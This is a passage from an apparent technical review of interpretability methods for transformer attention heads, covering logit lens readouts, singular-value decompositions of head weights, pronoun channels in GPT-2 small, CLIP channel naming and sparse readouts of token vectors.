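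The study covers ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu sorts the directions of the final state by their singular values in the unembedding and divides them into 20 equal bands. The bottom band contains the 5 per cent of directions that have the least effect on the logits for their length. For each text, the experiment replaces the part of the state $x$ in band $b$ with its average over other texts:

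$$\Delta x = -P_b(x - \mu_x),$$

where $P_b$ projects onto the band and $\mu_x$ is the average state. This keeps the mean and removes only the deviation. For comparison, Xu makes the same kind of change in random subspaces and rescales it to the same length.

Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did, but altered the model's predictions several times as much on average. They changed the most probable token in 25 to 48 per cent of the texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for random changes.

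The explanation is that most logits are irrelevant to the prediction. Let $\Delta\ell_a$ be the change in the logit of token $a$, $p_a$ its original probability, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. After removing any shift common to all tokens, the squared length of the logit change is

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{a<b} (\Delta\ell_a - \Delta\ell_b)^2,$$

whereas for small changes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

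$$K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a<b} p_a p_b\, (\Delta\ell_a - \Delta\ell_b)^2.$$

The first sum counts all pairs of tokens equally, and the second weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the logit difference between "cup" and "glass" can change which word the model predicts, while a much larger change in the difference between two absurd continuations has almost no effect on the prediction.

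Xu found that the difference between the two most probable tokens' vectors has several times the expected 5 per cent of its squared length in the bottom band. Much of this excess also appears for probable tokens in general. The share for pairs drawn according to their average probability was 7.2 to 10.8 times that for pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For the two most probable tokens in a given context, it was another 29 to 59 per cent higher.

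This is a problem for both readouts because token vectors have small components along these directions. The logit lens therefore gives the tokens low scores, and SOMP has few atoms that fit the directions well. A head could write the distinction between "cup" and "glass" into these directions without either word appearing in its list. Adding differences such as $u_{\text{cup}} - u_{\text{glass}}$ to the dictionary might help. One could also measure how much the head changes the difference between the model's two leading candidates on each input.

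However, a small singular value doesn't imply a small variance in the model's states. Averaged over two late layers, the bottom band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance. So principal components, which depend on the states and not on $U$, could still pick up these directions.

Xu also tested the directions in which the final states vary most. Changes along these directions altered the predictions 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of the same length. Variance therefore helps identify which directions affect the predictions, at least at this point in the model. But most of this effect came from larger changes in the logits. Relative to the squared length of the logit change, the high-variance directions had 0.4 to 2.5 times the effect of random ones, compared with 12 to 38 times for the bottom band.

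Variance can be a very poor guide to how much a direction in a single head's output affects token probabilities. Suppose all token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the normalising divisor is 1. A head's output varies by ±10 along the difference between two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, and independently by ±1 along the difference between "cup" and "glass". The first direction explains 99 per cent of the variance but raises either rare token's probability to only about 0.1 per cent. The second explains 1 per cent and multiplies or divides the odds of "cup" against "glass" by about 4.

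Xu's results concern the final state, so they don't show how often attention heads behave like this. The effect also varies across texts. The tenth of texts with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total, and for a typical text, the bottom band raised the loss no more than random changes did.

An informal series of experiments on 18 models compared the directions in which hidden states vary most with the vector of the token the model was about to write. The angles averaged 84 to 87 degrees. This doesn't show that the main variation has little to do with the prediction, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically form an angle of about 89.3 degrees, so an angle of 85 degrees represents more alignment than one would expect by chance. Small alignments can also add up. A vector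 at 85 degrees to each of twelve perpendicular axes is only about 72 degrees from the space they span.

In ten of these models, the experiments also scrambled groups of directions, all perpendicular to the predicted token's vector, about 70 per cent of the way through the layers while the model continued a story. Scrambling the group with the highest variance changed the first token 64 per cent of the time. Scrambling the next group left the text unchanged for about five or six tokens on average, and scrambling random directions left it unchanged for about 23. However, scrambling a high-variance group probably changes the state more, and the random controls matched only the number of directions. Unlike Xu's experiment, this one therefore can't separate the importance of a direction from the size of the change.

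The result is still consistent with how a softmax works, because a direction perpendicular to the predicted token can raise the logits of competing tokens. Such a direction can also affect later layers without favouring any particular token. Scrambling the high-variance directions changed the kind of response in 42 per cent of the continuations, for example from a story to an offer to help with one. A basis-based readout would probably rank these directions highly, but the nearest tokens might be poor labels for a choice about what kind of text to write.

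## Taking directions from the weights instead of the data

The logit lens, SOMP and TextSpan all start from outputs collected on a dataset, so their results can change when the dataset changes. A head's weights are another source of directions. They determine which directions the head can write in for any input, but not how much it will write along each one.

An attention head's output is $h = W_O W_V z$, where $z = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} x_s$ is the mixture of positions it attends to. All its outputs therefore lie in the column space of $W_O$, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. On a given dataset, they may fill only a small part of that space. If every prompt is about April, the data show only that the month head writes "April", while the weights show that it could write all twelve months but not that the other eleven never occur in the dataset.

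### One token list per singular vector

A singular value decomposition splits the head's combined matrix into separate channels:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k q_k^\top.$$

The vectors $q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that the head reads from, and the vectors $p_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that it writes to. The singular value $\lambda_k$ is the strength of channel $k$. For a given input, the output is

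$$h = \sum_k \lambda_k c_k\, p_k, \qquad c_k = q_k \cdot z.$$

Only the coefficient $c_k$ depends on the text, so multiplying $p_k$ by the unembedding gives one fixed token list per singular vector, up to 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. The idea goes back to Millidge and Black (2022), whom Yamagiwa and colleagues cite for relating singular vectors of these matrices to the unembedding.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because negating both $p_k$ and $q_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged. Negating them reverses the token list, so the bottom of the list is as informative as the top. The sign of $c_k$ determines which end the head promotes on a given input.

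The coefficients also connect this readout to the mean and the deviations. If $\bar{c}_k$ is the average coefficient over a dataset, then

$$\mu = \sum_k \lambda_k \bar{c}_k\, p_k,$$

and the variance of the outputs along $p_k$ is $\lambda_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_k)$. A large singular value thus means that the head could write strongly along $p_k$. It doesn't mean that the output varies much in that direction, or that the head uses it at all. The singular vectors coincide with the principal components of the outputs if the mixtures $z$ vary equally in all directions, but in general the two sets differ.

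The reading directions can be labeled too. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, treat them as features of the hidden states and describe them with automated interpretation. They report that more informative words, such as "Newton" compared with "he", have larger projections onto these directions, so heads write more strongly when attending to such words. A label for $q_k$ describes when the head uses a channel, and the token list for $p_k$ describes what it then writes.

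### Pronoun directions in GPT-2 small

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small this way. They included the bias terms by appending a constant 1 to each input, which gives each head 65 channels instead of 64. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun.

The table shows four of the channels they found. The last column is the singular value times the difference between the two average coefficients, which gives the distance between the head's average outputs along that direction.

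| Head | Top tokens | Singular value | Mean coefficient, "he" prompts | Mean coefficient, "she" prompts | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 |
| Layer 9, head 7 | their, Their, they | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.5 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 |
| Layer 11, head 7 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 |

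Head 7 in layer 9 has one channel for masculine pronouns and another for plural ones, which a single ranking would mix together. The channel of head 7 in layer 11 has by far the largest singular value in the table, and its tokens are clearly feminine. But the head writes about 17 units along this direction whether the prompt is about a man or a woman. Ahmad and colleagues describe the channel as encoding variance without a discriminative signal, but its coefficient hardly varies on these prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

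This channel is a real example of a constant offset. With equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, the mean accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the energy along this direction, compared with about 14 per cent for the channel of head 9 in layer 10. Unless the head's other channels outweigh it, an averaged logit lens would list "herself" and "her" for head 7 in layer 11, and a reader might conclude that the head distinguishes women from men. The weights alone would suggest the same thing, and only the coefficients show that the head doesn't make this distinction.

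To find the channels that matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues gave each one a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few channels as possible. For pronouns, about 3 per cent of the channels gave 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for the full model. The masks also preserved predictions better than keeping the channels with the largest singular values. The results were weaker on a task that involves comparing years, with an exact-match score of 0.33, against 0.86 for pronouns.

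A mask of 0 keeps a channel but feeds it activations from an altered prompt, ideally one with a small change that gives it a different answer. For pronouns, the altered prompt could be about a woman instead of a man. A channel that writes the same thing on both prompts can therefore get a mask of 0 even if the model depends on it. This happened to the constant channel in layer 11, whose mask was 0.000013. The masks measure whether the model depends on the difference between the two prompts, so they provide little information about $\mu$.

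Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the coefficients of the gender-related channels with their averages on prompts of the opposite gender. The next table shows how many of the model's original "he" or "she" predictions changed to the opposite pronoun, and the average margin, which is the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one. A strength of 1 is exactly this replacement, and higher strengths multiply the change.

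| Strength | "he" changed to "she" | Margin, "he" prompts | "she" changed to "he" | Margin, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | 2.53 | – | 2.84 |
| 1 | 83.5% | −1.10 | 4.7% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 100% | −3.82 | 67.0% | −1.73 |
| 5 | 100% | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 |

The paper's main text reports that these interventions flip predictions with perfect accuracy, but they do so only when amplified. The plain swap is the most informative test, because it uses coefficients typical of real prompts. It reversed most "he" predictions but few "she" predictions, although it removed nearly two thirds of the margin on "she" prompts. These channels evidently contribute to pronoun choice, but something else in the model also supports "she".

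The experiment added the changes to the final state, so no later layer could process them. Adding a vector with a high score for "she" at that point is bound to raise the score for "she", so the success of large changes is not strong evidence that the model uses the direction. The consistent difference in coefficients between the two kinds of prompt is more interesting.

### Naming the channels of CLIP

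Singular vectors of an image model can be described with text, even though they have no token lists. Gentile and colleagues take the 4,096 writing directions of the heads in the last four layers of a large CLIP model and map each into the space that images and texts share by applying the model's final LayerNorm and image projection. They rescale the result to length 1, then use their non-negative version of matching pursuit to choose concepts that describe it.

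Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, which would make matching singular vectors to text concepts unreliable. Gentile and colleagues therefore subtract the mean image embedding from each singular vector and the mean text embedding from each concept. The singular vectors come only from the weights, but the image mean comes from a large dataset of captioned images, although the paper's title describes the method as data-free.

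The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and centring makes this more of a problem, because subtracting the same mean from a vector and from its negative gives two results that aren't opposites. A non-negative fit also describes only the direction the vector points in. It would make sense to describe each singular vector and its negative, as one can read both the top and bottom of a token list.

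The dictionary came from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million concepts. It reproduced the singular vectors more closely than three smaller dictionaries, including the 3,498 descriptions from TextSpan, regardless of how many concepts the fit could use. Its size probably explains some of this advantage, since a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a close match by chance. But its finer distinctions between concepts may also matter. One of the smaller dictionaries had dropped concepts nearly identical to others, such as "scarlet red" next to "cherry red".

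Each channel has its own singular value, so one can edit a channel without changing the rest of the head. To reduce CLIP's reliance on image backgrounds, Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each channel's concepts related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value to zero for every channel rated 3 or higher. For unsafe content, they removed channels rated 4 or 5 and set the singular value to −1 for those rated 3. Setting the value to −1 reverses the channel's contribution but, unlike multiplying by −1, also discards its original strength.

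### Are singular vectors more than a convenient basis?

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, whether or not its singular vectors mean anything. The decomposition also requires these vectors to be perpendicular, but the directions a model uses for concepts need not be. Readable token lists are some evidence of meaning, but a few can turn up among thousands of vectors even if most of the vectors are arbitrary mixtures.

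The month head shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it detects each of the twelve months with a separate, perpendicular reading direction and writes them all with the same strength $s$. If every pair of month vectors has a cosine of 0.3, one singular vector points along the sum of all the months, with a singular value of

$$s\sqrt{1 + 11 \times 0.3} \approx 2.07\,s.$$

The other eleven singular values all equal $s\sqrt{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.84\,s$. When singular values are tied, any rotation of their singular vectors is an equally valid decomposition. The list for the sum would show the theme, but the other lists would have some months at the top and others at the bottom, and there might be no list for "April" alone. Exact ties are unlikely in real weights, but when two values are close, small details of the weights determine how the directions are mixed.

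Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigate when singular vectors match features, by which they mean the directions that represent a model's concepts. Their results concern $W_Q^\top W_K$, which sets a head's attention, not $W_O W_V$, which determines its output. They trained a small model that represents its inputs as sums of known features, together with an attention head that had to attend to a token pair when the first token contained one feature and the second contained another. The head's leading singular vectors aligned with those two features.

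They also prove a version of this result. If the head has to detect a single pair of features, $x_1$ in one token and $y_1$ in the other, training leads to a matrix with just one pair of singular vectors. These are proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features that can occur in each token are spread over the space. If they are spread equally in all directions, the singular vectors match $x_1$ and $y_1$ exactly. Otherwise, they are tilted. For example, if the only possible features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the singular vector for the first is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its cosine with that feature is 0.8, and it is perpendicular to the other one.

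The tilt makes sense for a detector, which should respond to one feature and ignore the other. Both sides of an attention matrix are detectors, and so are the reading directions $q_k$ of the output matrix. But the writing directions $p_k$ have a different function. A head can raise the logit of "April" by writing along April's direction, even if that direction overlaps with those of the other months. The theorem therefore gives no direct reason to expect $p_k$ to match a feature.

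With more than one pair, alignment also depends on the features being nearly perpendicular. In one run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. The features moved during training until those relevant to the head were perpendicular to the rest. However, the 20 pairs had different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, which avoids the problem of ties. In a large language model, many heads also share features, so the features can't move to fit any single head.

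Researchers can't observe the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If alignment holds, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. This supports alignment but doesn't prove it, since a few directions could dominate for other reasons.

For output directions, the evidence comes mainly from Ahmad and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have no formal justification for their assumption and tested only GPT-2 small. A more direct test of the assumption would be to rotate a head's singular vectors at random within its output subspace and train the masks again. This would show whether the singular vectors preserve the predictions with far fewer channels than the rotated directions do, or are just a convenient choice of basis.

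### Scoring tokens against the whole subspace

One can avoid this choice of basis by asking how much of each token's vector a head could write at all. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this as part of a study of the Projection Kernel, a measure of how much the subspaces of two heads overlap. They score token $j$ as

$$\left\| P\, \frac{u_j - \bar{u}}{\|u_j - \bar{u}\|} \right\|,$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean token vector and $P$ projects onto the span of the columns of $W_O$, after the final normalisation. The score is the cosine of the angle between the token's centred vector and the nearest direction the head can write. It is 1 if the vector lies entirely in the head's subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Dividing by the length keeps long vectors of rare tokens from dominating the list. Rotating the basis of the subspace changes nothing.

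The score needs a baseline. In GPT-2 small, a random unit vector would have on average 64/768 of its squared length in a head's subspace, which gives a score of about 0.29. Among 50,257 random vectors, the highest score would be a little under 0.4. A token at the top of a list is therefore informative only if its score is clearly above that level.

The lists for heads in the middle and late layers are often easy to interpret. Head 6 in layer 10 has many political words in its list, head 4 in layer 9 has personal pronouns, and head 5 in layer 8 has punctuation such as "?" and "!". The lists for heads in the early layers are harder to interpret, as are logit lens readouts from those layers.

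These lists show what a head can write. The score has no sign, so a token that the head always suppresses can rank as high as one that it always promotes. The lists for heads involved in copying names consist mainly of nouns, even for head 7 in layer 10, which works against copying. The score also ignores how often and how strongly a head uses a direction. If one channel has a singular value of 10 and another of 0.1, tokens that lie along either channel get a score of 1.

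Yamagiwa and colleagues say they don't know whether the head with the political words makes those words more probable. To find out, they applied a method similar to the logit lens to the heads' outputs on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and aggregated the resulting token probabilities. The results had no meaningful interpretation, which they attribute to the many contexts in the data that are unrelated to a head's top tokens.

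The result would look the same whether averaging diluted the political words or the head rarely or never wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show which readout is right. Averaging only over political texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

The Projection Kernel can reveal connections that no token list shows. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so it can compare what one head can write with what a later head reads. For two random heads in GPT-2 small, the expected value is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, out of a maximum of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 4 had unusually high overlaps with many later heads. At each position, this head attends mostly to that same position, and it may pass information to those later heads, although the residual stream also carries information forward without it.

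### Splitting the token instead of the head

Singular vectors split a head's output into parts but don't split the token vectors, so it can be unclear what a high score means. A head that raises the score for "bug" may be responding to software or to insects, and both meanings share one row of the unembedding. A longer list of top-scoring tokens might include "crash" or "beetle", which would hint at the meaning, but "bug" would still have only one score.

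Sparse Readout Prism, the method of He and colleagues, splits that score. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct vectors from a few features at a time, on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each row then becomes

$$u_j = \bar{u} + \sum_i g_{ji} f_i + \varepsilon_j,$$

where the directions $f_i$ are features that all tokens share, $g_{ji}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in token $j$, and the residual $\varepsilon_j$ is what the features fail to reproduce. In the main experiments, each row uses at most 256 features. Taking the inner product with a state $x$ splits the logit in the same way:

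$$u_j \cdot x = \bar{u} \cdot x + \sum_i g_{ji}\,(f_i \cdot x) + \varepsilon_j \cdot x.$$

The first term cancels in the difference between two tokens' scores. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the residual for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects, so the score for "bug" reflects the software meaning of the word.

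To check that this works more generally, He and colleagues used the contributions to predict the intended meaning of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. With eight features per meaning, balanced accuracy on Qwen3.5-2B was 89.9 per cent. It fell to 40.8 per cent when they chose the features using shuffled labels. Using the model's full state gave 95.8 per cent, so a few features retain most of the information about a word's meaning.

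The residual isn't always as small as in the "bug" example. Across six models, the features gave the correct sign with an error below half the original difference in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons. For one Gemma model, the reconstructed unembedding captured most of the variance in the rows but gave the same top token as the original on only 33 per cent of states, so here too, explaining variance doesn't guarantee preserving predictions. Reporting the residual next to the contributions at least shows when an individual explanation is incomplete.

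He and colleagues apply the method to states read by a lens, but the same formula works for a head's output or a singular vector $p_k$. It could show, for instance, that a channel raises "bug" entirely through software features. But the formula doesn't remove the problem with averaging, because the average contribution of feature $i$ to token $j$, $g_{ji}\,(f_i \cdot \mu)$, still depends on the outputs only through their mean.
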